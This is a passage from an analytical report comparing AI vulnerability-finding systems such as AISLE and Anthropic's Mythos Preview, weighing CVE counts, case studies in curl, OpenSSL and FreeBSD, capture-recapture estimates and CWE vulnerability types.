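Until the end of October, AISLE's records were spread more widely across projects than Anthropic's. Then a batch of 125 in FFmpeg, a widely used audio and video library, raised the largest project's share of AISLE's records from a tenth to a third. The 125 are separate entries in AISLE's list, and a media library that decodes dozens of old formats plausibly has that many flaws, but they are poor evidence of how AISLE's system would do on other software.

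GitHub told Garrity that no single project made up more than about 7% of the surge in the vulnerability reports it handles. A share of a third is unusual by comparison, although GitHub's reports come from many finders and so should be less concentrated than any one company's list.

The FFmpeg batch may also reflect a change in who assigns CVE numbers. In early August, AISLE announced 21 security issues in FFmpeg, of which only six had new CVE numbers. Later that month, AISLE's scope as a CNA widened to include other people's software. Of the 125 records in November, 121 have identifiers between CVE-2026-125064 and CVE-2026-125270, which suggests that one organisation numbered them in bulk.

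AISLE may have been that organisation, though its list doesn't name the CNA for each record. If it was, some of the jump from six records to 125 would come from CVE numbers being easier to get, not from a better system. An evaluator could check this quickly, because every CVE record names the CNA that assigned it. They could also check whether FFmpeg's maintainers accepted all 125 as vulnerabilities.

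### Reasons for the gap other than ability

Anthropic first restricted Mythos Preview to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which have little reason to credit the model for bugs in their own software. AISLE mostly works on other people's open-source code and reports under its own name, so a search for the company should find a much larger share of its work.

Garrity's figures suggest how large the private work could be. By May 2026, Chrome had disclosed 563% more vulnerabilities than a year earlier, VMware 181% more and Mozilla 157% more. Google confirmed that it took part in Glasswing but hasn't said which tools were behind Chrome's increase. Garrity suspects a combination of Mythos and Google's own models. If he is right, Anthropic and Google should both be credited with far more findings than the table lists for them, though nobody outside Google can work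 out how to divide the credit.

The same problem explains the blank row for MDASH. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in July, three times its previous record of 206, set a month earlier. But that isn't a count of MDASH's findings, since outside researchers also report flaws to Microsoft, and its staff can use other AI systems.

Disclosure policy also affects the totals. Anthropic reveals the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure window closes, and it considers how many reports a maintainer already has before sending more. According to its disclosure policy, it searches closed-source software only with authorisation, which limits it mostly to open-source projects. XBOW mainly tests customers' own systems, so a low CVE total is especially weak evidence about it.

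Anthropic probably spent more than AISLE. On top of Glasswing's usage credits and the outside firms' reviews, it gave the Apache Software Foundation $1.5 million to help maintainers cope with AI-driven changes. There is no comparable figure for AISLE, so we can't tell from the totals which company found more flaws per dollar. If AISLE spent much less, its results are more impressive than the table suggests.

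Public credit is also more valuable to a young company. In June 2026, AISLE launched Snapshot, a product that scans customers' code inside their own systems, and coverage of the launch cited AISLE's CVE total. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes the findings in curl, a widely used project, and then offers readers Snapshot. In November, the AI company Cohere acquired AISLE. A company in this position has a strong incentive to get a CVE number for every minor flaw that qualifies. Anthropic also benefits from publicity, but it already has other ways to sell its models.

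This incentive may lead AISLE to turn a larger share of its findings into CVE records than a laboratory would, even if both had found the same bugs. That isn't a reason to dismiss its records, because maintainers had to accept most of them and reporting minor flaws is useful.

### Should unpublished findings count?

Anthropic argues that finding vulnerabilities is now much easier than checking, reporting and fixing them, and that this human work is the bottleneck. If so, a count of published records measures how quickly people process the findings and badly underestimates what the model can do.

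The dashboard gives this argument some support. Anthropic's backlog of confirmed but unreported findings stood at 4,147 on November 2, more than six times AISLE's CVE total. Some of these findings won't count as new vulnerabilities, and AISLE must have its own backlog, but both numbers would have to be large to close the gap.

Even reporting the whole backlog wouldn't necessarily put Anthropic ahead on CVE records. So far it has one CVE identifier for every 22 reports. At that rate, the 4,147 findings in the backlog would add fewer than 200 identifiers, for a total of about 420, still well below 650. The rate should rise as maintainers deal with older reports, but about one in ten of the backlog would need an identifier for Anthropic to reach 650. So it is quite possible that Anthropic has found more real vulnerabilities than AISLE and will still have fewer CVE records next year.

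Other laboratory claims are harder to assess. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's statement that Glasswing had identified over 10,000 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI says Codex Security contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for critical and high-severity flaws, but claims only 10 CVE records. Without a list of the flaws, an outsider can't tell how many were duplicates or what "contributed to" means.

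The specialised vendors argue that findings like these shouldn't count until someone can check them. Fort (2026), in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, compares the two companies using only public advisories and CVE credits assigned by maintainers. He presents this restriction as the fair way to compare them, though he acknowledges that both may have private or embargoed findings. In his later post he calls CVE records "imperfect markers" but strong outside validation, since experts on the code have accepted each flaw as real and fixed it.

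Fort has good reason to distrust unpublished totals. In June, VulnCheck found that Anthropic claimed 88 security advisories, while its dashboard had shown only 27 fixed vulnerabilities for nearly three weeks. The ledger also omitted the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to introduce Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since added that flaw and published many more records, so outsiders can now check more of its claim, but they had to wait months.

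Specialised vendors don't always apply this standard to themselves. AISLE mentions several hundred discoveries in projects without CVE numbers, and these are no easier to verify from CVE records than Anthropic's backlog. XBOW's *200 Zero-Days, Zero False Positives* (2025) advertises more than 200 zero-days in web applications, many times the number of CVE records that Sonatype could credit to XBOW five months later. Fort's argument also relies on maintainers assigning the CVE numbers, which would no longer be true for any record that AISLE numbers itself.

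Counting fixed flaws is a reasonable compromise, because a fix shows that the maintainer took the report seriously even if no one published an advisory. By this measure the two companies look much closer. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 patched findings, about the same as AISLE's estimated 650 CVE records, most of which presumably describe fixed flaws. AISLE's count leaves out fixes without a CVE record, and Anthropic's appears to leave out most of the 271 flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

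Fort is right that the public record is the only part of this dispute that outsiders can settle, and AISLE is clearly ahead on that record. But AISLE doesn't publish how many reports it sends in total or how many of them maintainers reject, so its lead doesn't show how often its system is wrong.

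## Different systems on the same code: curl, OpenSSL and FreeBSD

AISLE and Anthropic mostly search different software, but both have worked on curl, OpenSSL and FreeBSD. Comparing them on shared code is fairer than comparing global totals, because both systems have the same flaws to find and the same maintainers decide which reports are real, how serious they are and whom to credit. Neither company can gain by picking an easier target or a CNA that assigns identifiers more freely. But they can still search at different times and with different amounts of effort.

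### curl

curl is a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, with about 176,000 lines of C code and perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, blogs about the security reports that the project receives, so curl is the best documented of the three cases. His team grades every confirmed flaw as Low, Medium, High or Critical.

| Date | Searcher | Flaws that curl confirmed | Severity |
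|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | AISLE | 5 | Low or Medium |
| May 6, 2026 | Mythos Preview | 1 of 5 claimed | Low |
| June 24 release | AISLE | 6 | Five Low, one Medium |
| August 24–27 | AISLE | 6 of 29 reports | Low |
| September 15 | Anthropic | 1 | High |
| October 14 release | AISLE | 18 | Below High |
| November 5 | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 5 of 45 claimed | Low |

Other AI systems had searched curl before Mythos Preview. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, estimates that AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVE records. Anthropic had offered him access to Mythos, but he never received it, so someone else ran the scan and sent him the report.

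That report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability. Three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that weren't labelled as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them.

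On May 11, he wrote that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing" and that he saw no evidence that it found more advanced issues than earlier tools had. But he cautioned that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find and that Mythos might do much better on other code.

The next release, curl 8.21.0, had 18 CVE records, the most of any curl release at the time. AISLE (2026) credits six of them to AISLE, three to the AI company with the next most, and one each to researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. One of AISLE's six, CVE-2026-8932, had been in curl since March 2001, so it was almost certainly in the code that Mythos had scanned seven weeks earlier. Three of the six were memory-safety errors, and the Mythos report had listed none. This is good evidence that the Mythos scan missed real flaws.

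The best-known comparison began on August 24, nine days before the next curl release, when Stenberg wrote on Mastodon that only three CVEs were pending. He added that Mythos "says it can't find any more" and that Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then searched the code, and a day later Stenberg posted "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29". By August 28, curl had ten pending CVEs, six of them from AISLE. AISLE says curl rejected only one of the 29 reports as a false positive and treated the others as minor bugs.

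The August result is evidence for AISLE in particular, not for specialised tools over frontier systems in general. Fort sums it up as six to zero against the frontier laboratories, but Stenberg's post also gave a zero for ZeroPath, a specialised tool. AISLE also didn't find the most serious flaw in that release, CVE-2026-19931, which curl (2026) rates Medium and credits to Martin Dukek, with no affiliation. curl rates all six flaws that AISLE found Low.

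Three weeks after the zero result, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find CVE-2026-92392, a flaw that can let a malicious server run code on a machine that uploads a file to it. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg calls it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time, although he thinks a real attack would probably just crash the program. It was the first High-severity flaw in curl since October 2023, and the project brought its next release forward by two weeks to fix it. Evidently there was still something for Anthropic's systems to find in August. Unless the flaw entered the code in those three weeks, AISLE's August search missed it too.

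Stenberg then asked AISLE for a full audit, which led to 18 CVE records in the October release. AISLE says that release had 24 records in total, but the title of its blog post gives 24 as the number the audit produced. Either way, AISLE's total for curl reached 35. Stenberg confirms that figure and says no other group or individual has ever found as many. Other finders still account for more than half of the 81 vulnerabilities curl had confirmed in 2026 by November.

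The curl project enrolled in OSS Scanner and received its first batch of reports in November. Of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities, the project confirmed five, treated 36 as ordinary bugs and dismissed three as not bugs. The patch suggested for the remaining one would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

The confirmed share was 11% for this batch and 21% for AISLE's in August, but these percentages are poor measures of precision. Between the two batches, curl raised its requirements for calling something a Low vulnerability, so the same maintainers judged them by different standards. AISLE's 29 reports may also include some that AISLE never claimed were vulnerabilities. With so few reports, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

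### OpenSSL

OpenSSL is the encryption library behind much of the web. Its January 2026 release fixed 12 flaws that AISLE found, including a High-severity one that might allow remote code execution, according to Particle.news' *OpenSSL Patches 12 Flaws Found by AISLE in Coordinated January Update* (2026). The result is impressive, but it doesn't compare AISLE with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced only in April.

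The April release is the one AISLE cites against Anthropic. The advisory that OpenSSL (2026) published on April 7 covers seven flaws and gives the date of each report:

| Flaw | Severity | First report | AISLE's report | Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-28386 | Low | January 6, AISLE | January 6 | March 10 |
| CVE-2026-28387 | Low | January 8, AISLE | January 8 | |
| CVE-2026-28388 | Low | January 8, AISLE | January 8 | |
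| CVE-2026-28389 | Low | February 13, Praetorian | March 30 | |
| CVE-2026-28390 | Low | March 26, Muhammad Daffa | March 30 | |
| CVE-2026-31789 | Low | February 16, Xint.io | | |
| CVE-2026-31790 | Moderate | February 23, Red Hat | | |

As AISLE claims, it has five credits and Anthropic has one. Fort stresses that Anthropic reported its one flaw 63 days after AISLE. But others also reported two of AISLE's five flaws before AISLE did. Five other people or teams had already reported one of these, CVE-2026-28389, the first of them 45 days before AISLE. If only first reports count, AISLE has three, Anthropic has none and other finders have four.

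The credits don't mention any AI system, but AISLE thinks that Anthropic's reporter, Alex Gaynor, was "likely using Mythos", which is reasonable but unconfirmed.

Fort published his comparison on June 17 and described April as the release in which the public record shows both companies active. But OpenSSL (2026) had published another advisory on June 9 that also credits both. It credits Gaynor with a Moderate flaw that nobody else reported and lists him as a later reporter of two more. It also credits Calif.io, working with Claude and Anthropic's researchers, with a High-severity flaw in the code that checks signed messages. AISLE's credits include a Low flaw that only it reported and a Moderate one that someone else reported first. A comparison that uses only the April release leaves out Anthropic's stronger results in June.

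### FreeBSD

When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it showcased a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD. Fort writes that AISLE searched FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished and that flaw had a patch, and found three more vulnerabilities. One lets an attacker on the local network run code with full privileges on any machine running a common piece of networking software. He counts three CVE records each for Anthropic and AISLE in that release cycle.

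He also thinks it extremely unlikely that Mythos found AISLE's three flaws first, because OpenSSL's advisory credited both Anthropic and AISLE when both had reported the same flaw, while the FreeBSD credits name only AISLE. This is a good argument that Anthropic hadn't reported the three flaws to FreeBSD, but a weaker one that it hadn't found them, given its backlog of unreported findings.

AISLE made the tally itself, and a tie at three each would be little evidence about which system is better even if both had searched at the same time. Fort's more interesting claim is that AISLE found serious flaws in code that Anthropic had just searched. The same thing happened in curl.

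### Is AISLE the better finder?

Fort argues that AISLE still finds zero-days in codebases after Mythos is "done" with them. But the later system can't lose this kind of comparison. In August, AISLE could have won six to zero but could not have lost by that score, because maintainers had already fixed what the earlier system found and its score therefore started at zero.

The same reasoning would make Anthropic the winner in the autumn. Anthropic found the High-severity flaw in September, after AISLE had searched the whole of curl, and five Low-severity ones in November, after AISLE's audit. These six findings are not enough to conclude that Anthropic outperformed AISLE, because each company missed flaws that the other found, as one would expect of two imperfect systems searching a large codebase.

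Flaws that remain after an earlier search are harder to find, so AISLE's August result is more impressive than six flaws in unsearched code would be. But earlier findings also help later searchers. Stenberg notes that whenever curl announces new CVEs, many researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. Mythos's May scan also used curl's past CVEs in this way. That scan came after AISLE, ZeroPath and Codex Security had searched the code, so Mythos faced the same difficulty in finding its one flaw.

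AISLE also replies that Stenberg published the zero result before AISLE ran its system, so AISLE couldn't have chosen a convenient baseline afterwards. Most company comparisons lack this strength, but it doesn't show that the two searches were alike. Stenberg's post didn't say which version of Mythos he meant, how long it ran or what it cost. AISLE submitted three of its six reports on the day of the post, so either its system is very fast or some of the work had started earlier. AISLE says it started after the post, but outsiders can check only the dates of the reports.

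AISLE's total for curl probably took much more effort than Mythos's. In May, one person ran one scan with Mythos, while Stenberg writes that several AISLE engineers spent "a lot of time and energy" on curl over about a year. AISLE's system also improved during that time. Three of the flaws it found in August had been in curl since versions 7.45.0, 7.46.0 and 7.71.0, so AISLE's earlier searches had missed them. Similarly, Mythos finding no flaws in August is a result for one version, run in one way.

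It's also unclear which models these cases compare. Fort says that AISLE uses "widely available or open-source-derived models", without naming them. If these include Anthropic's or OpenAI's public models, the results partly compare two harnesses around models from the same laboratories. AISLE's thesis is that the system matters more than the model, but none of these cases tests it, because nobody ran the same model in both harnesses.

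Different reporting thresholds could also explain some of the gap. Mythos's May report contained only five claimed vulnerabilities, while AISLE sent 29 reports in August. A cautious system may discard a doubtful finding that maintainers would have accepted as a Low vulnerability. Anthropic's 45 claims in November suggest it had become much less cautious by then.

AISLE has support from maintainers who sell neither system. After the August result, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains Linux's stable releases, wrote that he was "seeing the same for Linux", though he gave no numbers. AISLE also did well in three curl releases in a row, so the August result wasn't a fluke. There is strong evidence that AISLE's tools and engineers together find many real flaws in mature C code that other AI systems have already searched. The evidence that AISLE's system would beat Anthropic's with equal time and money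 is much weaker. Three projects are also a small sample, especially when one of the companies chose which results to publicise.

### Estimating what both systems missed

When two systems search the same code, the overlap between their findings can give an estimate of the total number of flaws. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If most of the second batch have marks, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the lake.

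A standard version of the formula, with a correction for small samples, is:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of flaws that the two systems found, m is the number that both found, and N is the estimated total. In OpenSSL's April release, AISLE is credited with five flaws and Anthropic with one, which is also among AISLE's five. The estimated total is 6 × 2 / 2 − 1 = 5, which would mean that AISLE found every flaw.

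This is wrong. The same advisory lists two flaws that neither company reported, and the June advisory shows that OpenSSL had received reports of at least eight others before the April release. So at least 15 flaws were known by then.

The formula gives such a bad answer partly because the sample is tiny. Whenever the first system has found everything the second found, n2 equals m and the formula reduces to N = n1, whatever the true number is. If Anthropic's single flaw had been one that AISLE missed, the estimate would have been 6 × 2 / 1 − 1 = 11 instead of 5.

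Several of the method's assumptions also fail:

- Every flaw should be equally easy to find. But six people or teams reported CVE-2026-28389, while several other flaws had only one reporter. When two systems both tend to find the easy flaws, they overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low.
- The set of flaws shouldn't change between searches. AISLE and Anthropic could both report CVE-2026-28386 only because OpenSSL hadn't yet released a fix. In curl, maintainers had fixed the earlier systems' findings before AISLE's August run, so AISLE had no chance to find them again. Using those results would make the estimate too high.
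- The lists should include everything that each system found. An advisory lists only what the maintainers fixed in that release, and leaves out any findings that a company hasn't reported.

Adding the eight pending flaws shows how incomplete lists affect the estimate. AISLE had reported two of them by April 7, which raises its total to seven. The other finders together had reported 12 of the 15 known flaws, including four that AISLE also reported. The estimate is now 8 × 13 / 5 − 1, or about 20. That is at least possible, but it's unreliable because the other finders are a mixed group of people and tools that searched at different times.

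### A fair trial

A fair comparison of AISLE and Anthropic would need both companies to search the same code under rules agreed in advance. The organiser would pick a single commit (a fixed snapshot of the code) for each of several projects, including some that AI systems have barely searched. Both companies would start on the same day with the same budget, including staff time. Each would have the same limit on the number of reports, so that neither could gain by sending in every doubtful finding.

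Neither company should be able to see the other's reports before both runs end. Since October 26, 2026, curl has asked people to submit Low and Medium vulnerabilities as public issues on GitHub, so a trial would need a private channel. The organiser would report any High or Critical flaw to the maintainers immediately, which wouldn't affect the comparison because both companies would keep working on the original snapshot.

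The maintainers should judge the reports without knowing who sent them. AISLE's staff have written dozens of commits for curl, and Stenberg describes the relationship as closer than with any other security organisation, though there's no sign that curl's team has favoured anyone. Removing names may not be enough, since a maintainer who has read hundreds of reports might recognise a company's style. The organiser could rewrite every report in one short format, which the maintainers would probably welcome anyway. When both systems find the same flaw, both should get credit, whichever reported it first.

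Under these rules, a score of six to zero would be much stronger evidence of a difference between the systems than it was in August. Suppose AISLE finds six flaws that Anthropic misses, and Anthropic finds none that AISLE misses. If the systems were equally good and the flaws were independent, the same system would find all six only about 3% of the time.

Capture-recapture would also work better. If one system found 12 flaws and the other found nine, with four in common, the estimated total would be 13 × 10 / 5 − 1 = 25. The systems would have found 17 of these between them, with recall of about 48% for the first and 36% for the second. True recall would probably be lower, because some flaws are hard for both systems to find and the estimate would still leave out many of those.

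To separate the model's effect from the harness's, the organiser could also run AISLE's harness with Mythos and Anthropic's harness with one of AISLE's models. Repeating each run several times would show how much the results vary by chance. Getting maintainers to judge the extra reports may be the hardest part to arrange. In May, curl was already receiving more than one security report a day, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them. A trial would have to pay maintainers for their time.

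## Types of vulnerability found

Even in a fair trial, a buyer would need to know which types of flaws a system found, as well as how many. A system that is good at finding memory errors in C libraries is of little use to a web shop, where SQL injections and missing permission checks are more likely problems. CVE records can include a CWE label for each flaw's type, so anyone can compare the types that different systems have found. The comparison depends on how the evaluator counts the labels and, even more, on which code each system searched.

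### The CWE hierarchy

CWE arranges weaknesses in four main levels, from broad to specific. One branch looks like this:

- **Pillar:** CWE-664, improper control of a resource through its lifetime. The ten pillars are the broadest groups.
- **Class:** CWE-119, improper restriction of operations within the bounds of a memory buffer (a block of memory set aside for data). A class usually doesn't depend on any particular language or technology.
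- **Base:** CWE-787, out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes before the start or past the end of a buffer. A base entry is specific enough to suggest ways of detecting or preventing the flaw.
- **Variant:** CWE-121, stack-based buffer overflow, in which the buffer is on the stack, where a program keeps the local variables of its functions. Variants are the most specific entries.

A branch of the hierarchy can contain two classes in a row, and an entry can have several parents. CWE-121, for example, also belongs under CWE-788, which covers any access past the end of a buffer.

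### How many types has a tool found?

Suppose a tool has five records, each with a different label:

| Label on the record | Base | Nearest class | Pillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-121, stack-based buffer overflow | CWE-787 | CWE-119 | CWE-664 |
| CWE-122, heap-based buffer overflow | CWE-787 | CWE-119 | CWE-664 |
| CWE-125, out-of-bounds read | CWE-125 | CWE-119 | CWE-664 |
| CWE-908, use of uninitialized resource | CWE-908 | CWE-665 | CWE-664 |
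| CWE-89, SQL injection | CWE-89 | CWE-943 | CWE-707 |
| **Distinct types: 5** | **4** | **3** | **2** |

The tool has found two to five types, depending on the level. Rarefaction doesn't correct for this difference, only for the number of records, so an evaluator should convert every label to the same level before counting. The base level is a sensible choice. A variant can be converted to its base, but a record labelled only CWE-119 can't be, because it could be an out-of-bounds read, an out-of-bounds write or something else.

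Some records have several labels. When an integer overflow (CWE-190) causes a heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122), the CVE rules treat the pair as one vulnerability, but the CNA can give the record either label, both, or CWE-680, which covers the combination. The NVD and CISA may add labels of their own, so merging all the sources usually gives a higher count of types than using only the CNA's labels. One solution is to split each record equally among its labels. Another is to keep only the label for the root cause, if it's clear which one that is.

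Vague and missing labels cause errors too. CWE-20, improper input validation, could describe an SQL injection, a buffer overflow or many other flaws, and MITRE discourages CNAs from using it when a more precise entry fits. The NVD also has two placeholders, "NVD-CWE-noinfo" and "NVD-CWE-Other", which a script would count as two more types unless it excluded them. Mosk used the NVD's labels, or the issuer's or CISA's where the NVD had none. Even so, 11,272 of the 177,104 vulnerabilities in Mosk's data (6.4%) have no known type.

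### MITRE's Top 25

MITRE published the 2025 edition of its Top 25 in December 2025, using 39,080 CVE records from June 2024 to June 2025. Cross-site scripting is first, followed by SQL injection, cross-site request forgery, missing authorization and out-of-bounds write.

MITRE gives each weakness a score of 100 × F × S. F is the number of records with that weakness, rescaled so that the most common weakness gets 1 and the least common gets 0. S is the average CVSS score of those records, also rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Frequency strongly affects the score because counts vary far more between weaknesses than average severity does. For example, the most common weakness would score 60 with an S of 0.6, while a weakness with an S of 0.9 but a third as many records would score about 30.

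The list therefore favours whatever people report most often. According to Mosk, three issuers that specialise in WordPress plugins and small web applications wrote a third of the records outside the Glasswing and Chinese firms before April 2026, and most of those flaws were injections. A tool that searches web applications could cover many of the Top 25 entries. Only six of the 25 are buffer errors or use-after-free flaws (seven with null pointer dereferences), so a tool that reported only memory errors would cover at most 28% of the list.

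Some entries on the list also overlap. CWE-121 and CWE-122 are both in the Top 25, and so is their parent, CWE-787. Two out-of-bounds writes, one on the stack and one on the heap, could therefore cover one entry or two, depending on how precisely the CNA labels them. Top 25 coverage is a reasonable measure of whether a tool finds common weaknesses, but a small difference between two tools may reflect only how CNAs labeled their findings.

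### Google's comparison of AI and other discoveries

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares flaws that AI probably found with all other CVE records. Its data on disclosures and attacks cover January 2025 to August 2026, but its risk ratings for the two groups cover only January to August 2026 and use Google's own system, which differs from CVSS.

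| | Likely AI-discovered | Other CVE records |
|---|---|---|
| Leads to remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| High risk | 4% | 3% |

(The risk ratings in the first column add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, describes the first group as "likely AI-discovered" but doesn't give its size or the rule Google used to identify it. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, or one in 431 of those disclosed, which implies about 61,000 disclosures. If Google's rule selected the same share of records as the rule Lbath and colleagues used (2.4% to 2.8%), a guess at the AI group's size would be roughly 1,600 vulnerabilities.

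Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in remote code execution, even if the group was much smaller than that. With only 100 vulnerabilities, the 95% interval around 50% would run from about 40% to 60%, well above 26%. The missing identification rule is a bigger problem. If Google relied on public announcements, for example, the AI group would overrepresent the impressive flaws that companies like to announce.

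The comparison group also includes some flaws found by AI. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges public data undercounts AI discoveries. Suppose AI found 20% of the flaws in the comparison group, and half of those lead to remote code execution. The share among the remaining flaws would then be (26 − 0.2 × 50) / 0.8 = 20%, so the real gap would be larger than the published one. But unannounced AI discoveries may be more ordinary than the ones Google identified, in which case the gap could be smaller.

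The mix of software in the comparison group also matters. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*, a Russian report on the study, writes that about 5,000 of the year's records mentioned the Linux kernel. Many kernel flaws are useful only to someone who already has access to the machine. Still, even if none of the 5,000 led to remote code execution, excluding them would raise the share of remote code execution flaws in the comparison group only from 26% to about 28%. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that, according to Google's researchers, a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, accounted for many of the year's disclosures.

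Remote code execution is a consequence of a flaw, not a type of flaw. It can result from a stack-based buffer overflow or from a command injection, in which a program passes an attacker's text to the operating system as a command. The 50% figure therefore doesn't show which programming mistakes AI finds most often, or that AI finds many more of the worst flaws, since the high-risk shares are nearly equal. Fewer than one in ten of the AI-discovered flaws that lead to remote code execution could have been high-risk. Google reserves that rating for flaws with a notable direct impact and no major obstacles to exploitation, and it expects attacks on them to be reliable and possible on a wide scale.

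Google's researchers wrote that the gap "largely likely reflects how research programs scope and deploy these systems", rather than AI's ability alone. Antipov explains that these programmes direct agents at critical components such as C and C++ libraries, runtimes and hypervisors (programs that run virtual machines). A person who searched only that code would probably also find an unusually large share of serious flaws.

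### Memory errors and injections

Securin, a company that helps customers decide which flaws to fix first, has published a more direct comparison of types. Verma (2026), in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, compared 186 records publicly attributed to AI with all 40,323 from 2026 up to that point. The article, from July, gives two sets of percentages without explaining why they differ:

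| Share of CWE labels | AI-discovered | All 2026 records |
|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | 50.1% or 57.7% | 18.4% or 19.0% |
| Injection | 4.2% or 3.8% | 23.0% or 20.1% |

With either set, memory corruption is about three times as common among the AI-discovered flaws as among all records, and injection is about a fifth as common. These ratios compare shares of labels rather than of records, so a record with two labels counts twice.

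The sample is small, and a few targets could dominate it. By late April, 31 Firefox records credited people using Claude. If Securin included them all, a single browser written largely in C++ and Rust would supply a sixth of the sample. XBOW's findings on websites would look very different, but most of them never become CVE records. Google noted a similar gap in its own data, since cloud providers often fix flaws in their services without requesting a CVE identifier. CVE records therefore make AI discovery look more concentrated on memory errors than it probably is.

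### Which flaws are easiest for AI?

Mosk calls a CVE record "AI-exposed" if its type is a memory-safety flaw, such as reading or writing outside a buffer or using memory after the program has released it. The idea comes from research that rates occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI. The label depends on the type of flaw, not on whether AI found it.

Mosk chose memory-safety flaws because they are the easiest for AI to check. To test for a possible buffer overflow, a model can write an input that should trigger it and run the program. A crash, or a warning from a tool that monitors memory, confirms with almost no effort that something is wrong. According to Irregular, Google's Big Sleep made its first discovery in real software in 2024, a memory error in SQLite that fuzzing had not caught.

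Systems that can't run the code do much worse. Irregular also describes how the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model, without any tools, to find a remotely exploitable flaw in the Linux kernel in 2025. Someone had to sort through roughly 50 false alarms for each real finding.

By Mosk's measure, 17.3% of CVE records published from January 2024 to September 2026 are AI-exposed. The share is 18.7% among records with a known type, though that figure also includes October. Missing labels could moderately affect the overall share, which would be about 24% if every vulnerability without a known type were a memory-safety flaw.

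Mosk's category of "machine-verifiable" flaws includes injections of database commands and scripts as well as memory-safety flaws. XBOW, for example, can test for cross-site scripting by loading the page in a browser and checking whether the injected script runs. So a machine can verify both the memory errors in Securin's sample and the web flaws that XBOW finds, even though they occur in very different software.

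The opposite category is "complex weaknesses", which no automatic test can confirm. It includes missing authorization checks, broken authentication, weak cryptography and race conditions. Suppose a website shows a customer invoice number 1002. Nothing crashes, and showing the invoice is a flaw only if it belongs to someone else. A harness that keeps only what it can reproduce automatically would probably miss many such flaws, even if its model had identified them.

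AI may still be able to find logic flaws. Quartz (2026) reported in May on a zero-day that Google linked to hackers using AI. The developer had hardcoded an assumption about whom to trust, which undermined the software's authentication. Google said that language models are suited to finding such flaws because they can reason about what a developer intended and notice contradictions that traditional scanners tend to miss. The argument is plausible, but one example doesn't show how reliably models find logic flaws.

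Disclosure totals also suggest that AI finds more than memory errors. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of CVE records rose in every class of vulnerability in 2026, when the total more than doubled. The rise in other classes could mean that AI is finding those types too, or it could have another cause, such as more people looking for flaws. The totals alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Using a method described later, Mosk also found increases in both memory errors and complex weaknesses at firms with access to Mythos Preview.

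### How much the choice of target matters

The types of flaw in a product depend heavily on the language its developers used. C and C++ let a program write outside a buffer, while languages such as Java and Python normally prevent this. As evidence for the benefits of memory-safe languages, Lbath and colleagues cite Google's figures for Android, where memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. The same AI system searching Android in both years would have found very different types of flaw.

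Mosk's data show the same effect across companies. Before Glasswing began in April 2026, the AI-exposed share was 33% for the Glasswing firms, 41% for Chinese firms and 15.5% for everyone else. The Chinese firms had the highest share even though they never had access to Mythos Preview. Many of them make routers, phones and cameras, and much of the software for these devices is written in languages that don't manage memory automatically.

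Raw profiles can mislead when systems' findings come from different mixes of targets. Suppose two systems are equally good, and memory errors make up 60% of the flaws that either finds in C code and none of the flaws it finds in web applications. If the first system gets 90% of its findings from C code and the second gets 10%, memory errors will make up 54% of the first system's findings and 6% of the second's, entirely because of the targets. An evaluator who compared the two systems separately on C code and on web applications would see no difference between them.

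When Lbath and colleagues study severity, they partly control for targets by comparing AI-attributed records with other records from the same issuers. Comparing vulnerability types in this way would be more informative than comparing AI discoveries with the entire CVE List, as Google and Securin did. This would work best for issuers that cover one project, such as curl, and less well for GitHub, which issues records for many unrelated projects.

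### Specialised tools and frontier systems by type

The types of vulnerability in the known findings don't divide neatly between specialised tools and frontier systems. Among the specialised tools, AISLE found six flaws in curl's June release, three of which were memory-safety errors. XBOW lists SQL injection, cross-site scripting, path traversal and server-side request forgery among its findings on HackerOne, and Hacktron AI discovered a command injection in BeyondTrust's remote access software.

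The flaws that frontier models find vary just as much. Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory corruption, but when Naveen Sunkavally used Claude on ActiveMQ, a Java program, he found a flaw that let attackers run code without corrupting memory. The same family of models can evidently find quite different types of flaw in different software.

No public data compares specialised tools with frontier systems by vulnerability type. Google and Securin each put all AI discoveries into one group. The closest comparison is the Berkeley scoreboard, on which Fort says AISLE leads Anthropic in the number of CWE types and in Top 25 coverage. But both measures favour the system with more records, and the number of types doesn't show which types each system is good at finding.

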